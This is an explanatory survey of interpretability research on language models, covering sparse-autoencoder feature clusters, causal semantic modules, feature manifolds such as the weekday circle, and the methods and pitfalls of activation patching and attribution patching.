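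In a Gemma cluster that is active on the word "of", the relative strengths of the "some of" and "all of" features track the quantity described. The text tends to contain something like "many of" when the "some of" feature is stronger, and "almost all of" when the "all of" feature is stronger. A GPT-2 cluster for "how" separates questions from statements of degree ("how difficult this issue is"). Ambiguous phrases such as "how I train you" activate several of its features at once, which Clarke and colleagues tentatively interpret as uncertainty in the model.

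These examples come from a search for interpretable clusters, so they don't show how common such clusters are. The clusters also became smaller and rarer as the SAEs grew. A small SAE may have to combine "red" and "circle" where a large one has a feature for "red circle". A cluster might therefore reflect the size of the dictionary (the SAE's full set of features) rather than how the model itself combines concepts.

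Grouping features by co-occurrence can also miss members. Each weekday feature is active only on its own day, so only the hub links them. A similar cluster for months lacks May, although the SAE has a feature for it. A cluster for number words includes "two" through "ten" but not "one".

### Modules for countries and relations

Clusters in recorded activity may have no effect on the model's output. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped features across layers of Gemma 2 2B and then intervened on the groups. They used an SAE with 16,384 features on the residual stream at each layer.

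Their method builds a graph for each prompt. At every layer it keeps the features that are among the five most active at any token. It links two features in adjacent layers if their activations correlate above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. It then drops features that are active on more than 1 per cent of tokens in a large corpus. Each connected piece that remains is a candidate module. Usually only two or three of these pieces per prompt had much effect on the output when ablated.

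Each prompt combined a concept with a relation. The prompts covered ten countries with three relations (capital, currency and language), 11 English words to translate into three languages, and eight verbs with five transformations, such as past tense or antonym. The China module consisted of the features shared by the China pieces from all three relations, and the capital module consisted of the features shared by the capital pieces from all ten countries.

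Before any intervention, the model gave "Beijing" a 97 per cent probability as China's capital. Ablating the China module changed the top answers to Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, which are capitals of other countries. Ablating the capital module instead shifted the answers towards "the" and "China", which are not capitals at all.

To steer the model, the team ablated the module for what the prompt asked about and amplified another. They counted a trial as a success if the model's answer fitted the amplified module. For example, on a question about China's currency, they ablated the China and currency modules and amplified those for Nigeria and capital. The model answered "Abuja" with a probability of 70 per cent. These questions were worded differently from the prompts that had produced the modules.

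| Task | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

When Deng and colleagues replaced only the relation, steering towards synonym, antonym or past tense never worked. When they also replaced the concept, it worked in 2 per cent of cases for synonyms and never for antonyms or past tense. They suggest that attention heads may handle these relations. Ablating the verb modules also damaged unrelated tasks, lowering accuracy on country facts from 100 to 73 per cent, whereas ablating the country modules left accuracy at 93 per cent on translation and 100 per cent on verbs.

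The team also steered country facts using only the single feature whose ablation changed the output most, with success rates of 83, 83 and 75 per cent. The modules did better, but this comparison doesn't fully isolate the benefit of using a group. An automatic rule picked the single features, while the team chose the modules partly by hand, looking for pieces whose ablation changed the answers in the expected way. For translation and verbs, they merged several pieces. A fairer test would choose both by the same automatic rule and also test equally large sets of other active features.

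Correlation within one short prompt is also a loose criterion. Two features that are active only at the word "China" have a correlation of 1, whatever they represent. A module may include features for anything distinctive about that token, and comparing prompts can't remove them if every prompt contains the word. The features' published descriptions did little to help check this. No module from the Spain prompts had a description mentioning Spain, and some features in modules for "beautiful" had descriptions about Scotland. The country results are good evidence that the modules affect which country the model answers about, but weaker evidence that each module contains only its own concept.

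### When an overlap means something

If two features are often active together, the inputs that activate both might correspond to a concept of their own. Zhang and colleagues studied such overlaps with formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that relates sets of objects to sets of properties. For a set of features $M$, let $g(M)$ be all the inputs on which every feature in $M$ is active. For a set of inputs $A$, let $f(A)$ be all the features that are active on every input in $A$. A node is a pair $(A, M)$ in which each determines the other:

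$$g(M)=A,\qquad f(A)=M$$

The nodes form a lattice when ordered by which input sets contain which others. A lattice is something like a family tree in which a node can have several parents.

In a standard ReLU SAE, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. The region where several features are all active is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Such overlaps work well for identifying a concept surrounded by others. In a two-dimensional test, the best single feature identified such a concept with an F1 score of 0.41, and the overlap of seven features reached 0.89. But if a concept forms a ring around another concept, no overlap can include the whole ring without also including the middle.

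Zhang and colleagues studied overlaps between real features using 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and about 169,000 tokens. They found a rule that described the overlap well, with an F1 score above 0.7, for 31 per cent of overlaps. For inputs on which one feature was active and the other was not, the share was only 1 to 4 per cent. Some overlaps were straightforward conjunctions, such as a feature for ancient names and one for outdated words overlapping on words like "ancient" and "fossil". Others were less predictable. For example, a feature for forms of "add" and one for sorting verbs overlapped on "add", "insert" and "delete". Some overlaps had no recognisable meaning, even when the two features were active together 18 times as often as expected.

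Whether a description of an overlap predicts which new tokens will activate both features is a more useful test of the overlap's meaning than how often the features activate together. The test still needs a broad sample of tokens. One feature seemed to detect words beginning with "b", but a rule based on that description scored 0.93 on held-out tokens and only 0.55 on the full vocabulary. The feature was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so "has a b near the start" was closer to the concept it detected.

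The overlaps also suggest that absorption happens between two concepts that partly overlap. It is usually described as a specific concept taking over part of a general one that contains it, but in 99.99 per cent of cases neither feature's inputs contained the other's. About half of the absorbing feature's tokens did not begin with the letter. For instance, the "st" feature is also active on "estanding".

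Checking which features are active together doesn't help when several features divide a concept between them. Features for Monday and Tuesday, for example, may never be active on the same token, although they plainly belong together.

### Weekdays on a circle

In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that SAE features for the days of the week map out a circle. Clarke and colleagues saw a similar ring in their weekday cluster, with the days in calendar order. An idealised version puts day $k$, counting from Monday as 0, at

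$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

The angle alone identifies the day, but a circle needs two dimensions, so the day of the week is a multi-dimensional feature, one that occupies a plane rather than a single direction. The circle also encodes how close the days are to each other in the week. On a circle of radius 1, Monday is 0.87 from Tuesday and 1.95 from Thursday, whereas seven perpendicular directions of length 1 would put every pair of days 1.41 apart.

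In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for more such shapes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and applied PCA to the activations at the last token. Days formed a circle, years a helix, and colours a curved surface organised by hue and lightness. Temperatures and ages lay along straight or curved lines.

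The team then tested whether position on the curve affects the output. They divided the temperatures into bands, averaged the activations in each, and moved a prompt's activation in small steps from one average to the next. The probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly. The same held for other concepts, including colours. This is good evidence that the region affects the model's output, although it doesn't show that later layers use the curve itself.

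To analyse several shapes at once, Bhalla and colleagues replace the sum of directions in the linear representation hypothesis with a sum of points on manifolds:

$$x=\sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present, $m_i$ is a position on concept $i$'s manifold, and $f_i$ places that position in activation space. For a text about a hot Tuesday, the formula would add a point on the temperature curve to a point on the weekday circle. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear hypothesis. They don't claim that real models follow it exactly, and they describe the word "manifold" as partly a hope.

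### Capture, tiling and dilution

An SAE can reconstruct a curved shape in several ways. It captures a manifold if one small set of features $S^*$ suffices for every point on it:

$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_{i\in S^*}z_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }x\text{ on the manifold}$$

The set may have only as many features as the space containing the manifold has dimensions, which is two for the weekday circle. In practice two may not be enough, because ReLU activations cannot be negative, and non-negative amounts of two directions reach only the points between them. Unless a constant offset helps, covering the whole circle takes three directions, such as the three 120 degrees apart that represented French, Tuesday and plural in the earlier example.

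In tiling, each feature instead covers part of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish a clean form, shattering, from a messy one, dilution.

| | Features for the weekday circle | Active on Tuesday | Typical relation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Two or three | The same ones as on other days | Active together |
| Shattering | Seven, one per day | Tuesday's feature | Mutually exclusive |
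| Dilution | Perhaps twenty, with overlapping ranges | Several, some also active on Monday or Wednesday | Mixed |

All three can give a good reconstruction, so a low reconstruction error doesn't tell us which has happened.

To see when each occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built data from known manifolds. They made six variants of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, scaled all 48 to the same size, and placed each in a randomly chosen subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained Top-K SAEs with 512 features on two million of these points, varying the number $k$ of active features from 3 to 25.

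They then measured capture one manifold at a time. From the trained SAE, they picked the $n$ feature directions that best explained the manifold's true contribution $m$ to the data points. They set all other features to zero, decoded the rest into $\hat m$, and calculated

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum\lVert m-\hat m\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert m-\bar m\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar m$ is the average contribution. A value near 1, with $n$ equal to the manifold's number of dimensions, means the SAE has captured it.

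The SAEs captured the manifolds best with around $k=4$ active features. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared features, and with many more, several redundant features were active at each point. Even at $k=4$, capture can't be complete, because four of these shapes together span about ten dimensions on average, and four active features can't reproduce every point in ten dimensions.

The team repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B, using five types of SAE with 32,768 or 65,536 features. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of chosen features passed the manifold's number of dimensions, because the SAEs were diluting the manifolds. For calendar years, many SAEs had some features for the last digit, active every ten years, and others for the decade. Someone who looked at only one of these features would have little reason to suspect that the years lie on a curve.

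### Finding the group with an Ising model

If a concept is spread over many features, one still has to find which features belong to it. Grouping features whose directions are similar can miss such a group. On the idealised weekday circle, this method would link Monday to Tuesday, whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.62, but Monday and Thursday have a similarity of −0.90, so they look like opposites. Under capture, the two features that span the plane may be perpendicular, with a similarity of 0.

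Bhalla and colleagues use activation patterns instead. They reduce each feature to a value $s_i$, which is +1 when the feature is active and −1 when it isn't, and fit an Ising model, originally a model of magnetism:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the tie between two features once all the others are known. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if one tends to exclude the other. From the formula, the odds that feature $i$ is active, given the rest, are

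$$\frac{p(s_i=+1\mid\text{rest})}{p(s_i=-1\mid\text{rest})}=\exp\Big(2h_i+2\sum_{j\ne i}J_{ij}s_j\Big)$$

Fitting the model therefore means predicting each feature from all the others by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets weak couplings to zero. If two features occur together only because each tends to occur with a third, the coupling between them should be close to zero.

The next step groups features that have strong couplings, whether positive or negative. Mutually exclusive weekday features can therefore form a group, just as features that are always active together can. Finally, the method checks whether the activations within each group lie close to a low-dimensional shape. On the synthetic data, the method recovered the known manifolds, and the groups were clearest when roughly 8 to 16 features were active.

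The comparison on Llama covered five measures of similarity but only nine features, the three most relevant to each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). Ising couplings separated the concepts cleanly, while similarity of direction did not. But conditional co-activation, which is how often one feature is active when another is, worked about as well as Ising couplings, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer the more elaborate Ising model.

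Mutual exclusion may also be hard to detect in ordinary text. Suppose the Monday and Tuesday features are each active at one token in a thousand. If they were independent, they would both be active at about one token in a million, so never seeing them together in a million tokens would be very weak evidence of exclusion. In the synthetic data, each manifold was present in one data point in twelve, which makes exclusion much easier to detect. As with SNMF, separate concepts that often appear together may also end up in one group.

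The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias when run on a full SAE. It also found a new group that seems to track how uncertain a measurement is in scientific writing. Bhalla and colleagues treat such groups as hypotheses and call it a workaround to group features after training.

### How tiling can use up a dictionary

Every feature used to tile a common manifold is unavailable for a rarer concept. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) analyzed how serious this could become in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. One feature is enough for a concept that is simply present or absent. But when they trained small SAEs on points on a circle, the loss kept falling slowly as they added features, until there were dozens.

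One reason is that the sparsity penalty keeps falling as the number of directions grows, though by smaller amounts. For an exact reconstruction, a point halfway between two neighboring directions needs activations that sum to 1.41 with four evenly spaced directions, 1.08 with eight, and 1.01 with 24.

Michaud and colleagues treat training as the problem of dividing $N$ features among concepts. Concept $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means that rare concepts are rarer still. With $n_i$ features, its remaining loss is $n_i^{-\beta}$, so a smaller $\beta$ means slower improvement. The best division minimises

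$$\sum_i p_i\,n_i^{-\beta}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i n_i=N$$

At the optimum, one more feature must bring the same benefit wherever it goes, so $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is the same for every concept. This gives

$$n_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the exponent is steeper than −1, and the most common concepts take up most of the dictionary, however large it is. The number of concepts with at least one feature then grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so it becomes a smaller share of $N$ as $N$ grows. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million features represented just 3 million concepts.

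It is unclear whether this happens in real SAEs, because nobody knows the true values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The result also depends on the shape. When the team let the distance from the centre vary as well as the angle, their SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. Real manifolds may vary in this way too, since Clarke and colleagues' weekday ring was several concentric rings. The dilution in Llama suggests that real SAEs do tile, since those SAEs used more features than the shapes had dimensions. But that result concerns the features for each manifold, and doesn't show whether manifolds take up a large share of the dictionary.

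### Does geometry explain unstable features and brittle steering?

SAEs trained on the same data often learn different features, and amplifying a single feature often has weak or erratic effects. Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved representations explain both. Many different sets of features can tile the same curve and reconstruct it, so two SAEs may learn different sets that are both valid. If a feature covers only part of a curve, amplifying it can push the activation off the curve.

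For unstable features, they compared SAEs of different designs. The feature directions matched poorly. Activations matched only slightly better on random texts, but they matched well on texts from a single manifold. This fits their explanation, but a simpler one is that all these SAEs reconstruct the same activations fairly accurately, so they might also agree on any narrow set of texts. One control would be to repeat the comparison on equally narrow sets of texts that don't vary along a curve.

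A more direct test would train the same SAE several times from different starting weights, on synthetic data that mixes manifolds with simple directions. If geometry is the cause, the features for the manifolds should change between runs, while those for simple directions should recur. Features should also vary more for continuous quantities such as temperature than for weekdays, which form seven distinct clumps, so every run might learn one feature per day.

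The weekday circle shows how steering could go wrong. Suppose an activation is at Monday, and we add Thursday's direction with strength 1. The result has an angle halfway between Tuesday's and Wednesday's, and is 0.45 from the centre instead of 1. With strength 3, the angle is close to Thursday's, but the point is more than twice as far from the centre as any real day. Removing Monday before adding Thursday avoids both problems. Deng and colleagues replaced one country with another in a similar way.

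Bhalla and colleagues did not test this explanation, because they moved activations between averages of real ones instead of steering with SAE features. A test would compare three interventions on the same prompts: amplifying one feature, moving the same distance along the curve, and replacing the whole group's activations with those for another value. It would measure the intended change and any damage to the rest of the output, and it would include some concepts that lie along a single direction. If amplifying one feature is just as unreliable for those concepts, curvature can't be the main cause. The existing evidence is mixed, since single features were enough for 83 per cent of Deng and colleagues' country replacements.

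## How activation patching works

Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, derives from a technique in medical statistics for separating the routes by which a treatment affects an outcome. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) adapted this technique to language models. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In a language model, the treatment is a change to the prompt, the outcome is the prediction, and the mediator is a component such as a neuron.

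One of their prompts was "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the relative change, $13.1/0.14-1\approx93$. They measured the indirect effect through one neuron by leaving "nurse" in the prompt but setting the neuron to the value it had taken with "man". They measured the direct effect by changing "nurse" to "man" but holding the neuron at its "nurse" value. A researcher can run the same network under either condition, or any mixture of the two, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

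In GPT-2 Small, intervening on ten of the 144 attention heads changed the bias as much as intervening on all of them. Many heads reduce the effect, and the total for all 144 already includes those reductions, so the other 134 may still affect the bias.

Activation patching has several other names, including interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal tracing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) advises against the term "causal tracing" because some researchers use it only for a version that adds random noise to the prompt.

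### Two stock tasks

Much of the patching literature uses the same few tasks. Two of them appear throughout the rest of the subject.

| Task | Clean prompt | Answer | Counterfactual prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | The athlete | confuses | The athletes | confuse |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to | Mary | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to | John |

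In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in sentences of varying difficulty. In "The key to the cabinets is", for example, a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "are". Indirect object identification (IOI) became a standard task after Wang and colleagues described a circuit for it in GPT-2 Small in 2022. A circuit is a small set of components and their connections that researchers claim produces a behaviour.

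Both tasks have one right answer and one obvious wrong answer, which are swapped in the counterfactual prompt. The two prompts in a pair should also have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

### The procedure

For the IOI pair, a patching experiment goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and record the output.
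3. Run it on the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved clean value. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered value.
4. Compare this output with the outputs of the first two runs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each component, layer and token position of interest.

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda patches the whole residual stream, one layer and one token at a time. The two prompts are identical until the second clause, so patches at earlier tokens change nothing. In the early layers, only a patch at the name that begins the second clause changes the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last token, "to", where the model makes its prediction. The information about who gave the bag must therefore move from the name to the last token in those layers.

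A component's apparent importance therefore depends on the token at which one patches it. Finlayson and colleagues found that when the verb directly followed the subject, the effects of GPT-2's most influential neurons kept increasing up to the highest layers. When even a single adverb separated them, the effects peaked in the upper-middle layers and fell to zero at the top. They concluded that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement. The "neurons" here, as in Vig and colleagues' study, are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, not MLP neurons.

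If they patched at the subject's token, as Vig and colleagues did at the word for the profession, there is a simpler explanation in which a single mechanism produces both patterns. Without an adverb, the subject is the last token, so a change there can affect the prediction even in the top layer. With an adverb, changing the top layer's activations at the subject can't affect the prediction, because no later attention head can carry the change to the last token. Patching at every token between the subject and the verb would help decide between the explanations.

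### Measuring recovery

The usual metric is the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. In the IOI example, "Mary" is the right answer, and the metric stays the same in all three runs. Logit differences vary from prompt to prompt, so researchers rescale them:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

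Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the counterfactual prompt, and 2 after patching. The recovery is then

$$\frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)}=\frac{3}{4}=0.75$$

The patch has closed three quarters of the gap. Mary is about 20 times as probable as John on the clean prompt. On the counterfactual prompt, John is 2.7 times as probable as Mary, but after the patch Mary is 7.4 times as probable as John.

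Several components in a chain may each have a recovery near 1, because each passes on what the previous one computed, so recovery doesn't measure a component's share of the credit. Recovery can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the patch had lowered the logit difference to −2, the recovery would be −0.25, meaning that the clean activation pushes the model towards the wrong answer. If the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, the denominator is close to zero and small fluctuations produce huge recoveries, so it is worth checking that the model can do the task before patching.

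### Noising and denoising

The procedure above, called denoising, puts a clean activation into the counterfactual run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a counterfactual activation into the clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on keeping the clean one.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". The counterfactual prompt is two random words.

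| Component patched | Denoising | Noising |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Nobel" | No effect | Breaks the completion |
| Embedding of "Peace" | No effect | Breaks the completion |
| Attention head | No effect | Breaks the completion |
| Neuron | Restores the completion | Breaks the completion |

Denoising the head alone fails because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". Denoising the neuron succeeds because its saved activation already reflects clean versions of everything before it. Someone who used only denoising might conclude that only the neuron matters. Noising finds every component in this example, but it can miss one that has a backup. The result of one test doesn't imply the result of the other.

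### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation also replaces an activation, but with a value that doesn't come from a matched prompt. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on every English sentence, plus 1 if the subject is plural, and half the sentences in a dataset have plural subjects. When the subject is plural, the activation is 6.

| Replacement | New value | What the change does |
|---|---|---|
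| Zero | 0 | Removes "English" along with "plural" |
| Mean over the dataset | 5.5 | Removes the information about number, using a value the neuron never takes |
| Resampled from a random English sentence | 5 or 6 | Makes the number random |
| Taken from a singular counterfactual | 5 | Turns "plural" into "singular" |

Zeroing this neuron might ruin the prediction even if the model did not use the information about number. Patching from a matched counterfactual prompt changes only that information. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend matched prompts over ablation for this reason, and because the inserted values are less likely to be unnatural for the model.

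The choice of counterfactual prompt also determines what an experiment can find. For example, suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Activations from "The Louvre is in" help locate where the model handles the landmark, while activations from an Italian version of the sentence help locate where it represents the language. Comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" helps locate where it selects which fact to recall. The three experiments could test the same components of the same model and highlight different ones.

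Causal tracing adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, so it doesn't need a matched prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether this gives the same results as using matched prompts. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they used 145 matched pairs of prompts and denoised five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. The patching effect had a clear peak in the middle layers, around layer 16, when they used noise, but a much weaker one when they used matched prompts. Across the different numbers of layers they patched together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

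Noise does not always exaggerate effects, since matched prompts gave more concentrated effects than noise in some arithmetic tasks with another model, GPT-J. But Zhang and Nanda found tentative evidence that noise disrupts normal processing. In the IOI circuit, "name mover" heads attend to one of the names and copy it to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. On matched counterfactuals, they did the same with the names switched. With noise, they divided their attention almost equally, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

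The team then restored the clean values of an earlier group of heads that steer the name movers. Recovery was 1.04 with matched prompts, but only 0.49 with noise. The noise may have damaged other inputs to the name movers, which restoring one group of heads could not repair.

The choice of word to change also had a large effect. Most of the standard settings detected only one of the three main name movers when the repeated name in the second clause was changed, but almost every setting detected all three when the two names in the first clause were changed.

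### Choosing the metric

The logit difference suits transformers because each component adds its output to the residual stream, and the logits are roughly a linear function of the stream at the end. A component that adds 2 to the logit difference therefore adds about 2 whatever the other components contribute, but its effect on probability depends on their contributions. If only two answers are possible, raising the logit difference from −5 to −3 increases the probability of the right answer by 4 percentage points, whereas raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 increases that probability by 46 points.

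Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 Small has two heads that lower its score for the correct name. On the matched counterfactuals, that name's average probability was 0.03, so no patch could lower the average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a drop of about 0.027. One of the two heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so it fell short of that threshold. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability but still detected both using the logit difference.

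However, the logit difference can give a false positive. In the example above, the counterfactual run favours John, with a logit difference of −1. Suppose a patch destroys the model's ability to tell the names apart, so that both receive the same score. The logit difference rises to 0, and the recovery is 0.25, although the patch has restored nothing. Looking at the two logits separately would show that John's score had fallen and Mary's had not risen.

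KL divergence measures any change from the clean run's next-token probabilities, so it helps judge whether a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. Accuracy changes only when the model's answer switches between right and wrong. If ten components each contribute a tenth of what the model needs to prefer "Mary", patching one changes accuracy only on prompts where the model was already close to switching. For a first search, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, since the forward pass takes nearly all of the compute, and relying most on the logit difference when the results conflict.

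### Attribution patching

Each patch needs its own forward pass, so the compute adds up quickly. According to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position on a 1,024-token prompt. Testing them all would take 2.7 billion forward passes for a single pair of prompts.

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together. It treats the metric $M$ as a straight-line function of each activation, with the slope it has in the unpatched run. For denoising, the estimated change in the metric is

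$$\widehat{\Delta}=(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{counterfactual}})\cdot\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\right|_{a=a_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

If a neuron's activation is 1 on the counterfactual prompt and 3 on the clean one, and the slope is 0.4, the estimate is $2\times0.4=0.8$. Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass, the calculation normally used in training, gives the slopes for every component at once. Nanda estimates that patching every attention head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt is about 30,000 times faster this way.

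The estimate fails when the slope changes too much between the original value and the patched one. Attention weights are a common example. As a single key (the vector an attention head uses to decide how much weight to give a token) varies, the weight follows an S-shaped curve, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. At $x=6$ the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0025. A patch that moves $x$ to −6 reduces the weight by 0.995, but attribution patching predicts a reduction of only 0.03. Kramár and colleagues avoid this error by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the straight-line estimate only for the rest of the model.

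Attribution patching can also fail when a component affects the output by two routes that nearly cancel. Suppose its direct effect is 1.00 and its effect through later layers is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the method estimates the second effect as −0.99, an error of 10 per cent, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the slopes through one layer at a time and averaging the size of the estimates, which requires one backward pass per layer. They use attribution patching to rank components, then run real patches starting from the top of the list. This removes false positives, but it can still miss a component whose estimate was wrongly close to zero.

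Large changes are also harder to estimate than small ones. Nanda found the approximation decent for the outputs of attention heads and poor for the whole residual stream. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyzed the error by adding the next term of the approximation. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ describes how the slopes themselves change, then

$$\Delta\approx\widehat{\Delta}+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

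The correction depends mainly on nonlinearities in later layers, and the patched neuron's own nonlinear function gave a poor estimate of it. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the local value gave errors above 750 per cent, worse than making no correction.

They also define a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. If the score is near 0, the estimate is probably sound, but if it is near 1, even the estimate's sign could be wrong. On Llama 3.1 8B, applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent.

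It is less clear when one would use the score and the correction in practice. Both need $\delta^\top H\delta$ for the component, which takes one forward and two backward passes, while a real patch gives the exact answer in one forward pass. For a short list of doubtful components, patching them seems simpler. The analysis is more useful as a warning that a small attribution score may be weak evidence of a small effect when the component has a large activation change and many nonlinear layers after it.

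### Placebo patches

Even an exact patch can change the output merely by disturbing the model. One control is to apply a patch of the same size somewhere that shouldn't affect the output if the hypothesis is right.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, used placebos to test whether models rely on their chain of thought, the reasoning text they write before an answer. They patched hidden states at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning, and measured how much the log-probability of a reference answer fell. They then patched the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning, averaging over several draws. Leaving out safeguards for very small values, their index at each layer is

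$$\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{reasoning}}-\Delta_{\text{placebo}})}{\Delta_{\text{reasoning}}+\Delta_{\text{placebo}}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is a fall in log-probability, counted as zero if the log-probability rose. If the falls are 0.8 and 0.2, the index is 0.6. If they are 0.8 and 0.7, it is only 0.07, because most of the damage would have occurred wherever one patched. Without the placebo, the two cases would look the same.

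The placebo matches only the number of tokens. The activations at the random tokens might hardly differ between the two runs, in which case patching them would change too little for a fair comparison. A stricter placebo would also match the size of the change. For a group of neurons, it could patch the same number of other neurons in the same layer, at the same tokens, whose activations change by a similar amount.

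A placebo also doesn't help if the experiment measures the wrong outcome. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) patched SAE features for relations between words, such as antonymy, in three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe on the features, selected those with the largest weights, and either set them to zero or inserted them into examples with unrelated words. In Llama, this reliably shifted the probe's classification, but Diera and Scherp did not measure the model's own predictions and explicitly make no claim about them.

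Some of that shift follows from the design, because a linear probe's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, and removing the inputs with the largest weights will usually change the score a lot. The experiment shows that a few features carry much of the information the probe uses. To find out whether the model uses them too, one would make the same change and check whether the model gets worse at completing a sentence such as "The opposite of hot is".

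### Patches built from a hypothesis

Researchers usually patch in a copied activation, which doesn't explain the activation's structure. In a more demanding experiment, they build the replacement from a theory of how the model represents the input, then check whether it works as well as the real activation.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, did this with tensor product representations, a way of encoding which word plays which part. In "the linguist will see the student", "linguist" fills the subject role and "student" the object role. The theory gives each word a vector $f$ and each role a vector $r$. It joins a word to its role by the outer product $f r^\top$, a table containing every entry of $f$ multiplied by every entry of $r$. The whole activation is then

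$$h\approx W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^\top\Big)+b$$

where "vec" lays the table out as a list, and $W$ and $b$ are learned. Because the parts simply add, replacing "actor" with "linguist" as the subject should change the activation by

$$W\,\text{vec}\big((f_{\text{linguist}}-f_{\text{actor}})\,r_{\text{subject}}^\top\big)$$

whatever the verb and the object are.

The test prompts had the form "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". The counterfactual began with "the actor". Zhang and McCoy did ordinary patching at every layer and token, then repeated it with activations computed from the other prompt's activations and the predicted difference. The two versions had almost identical effects on the model's output, with correlations above 0.999 in OLMo 2 13B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, and average differences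 in recovery of about 0.001 or less.

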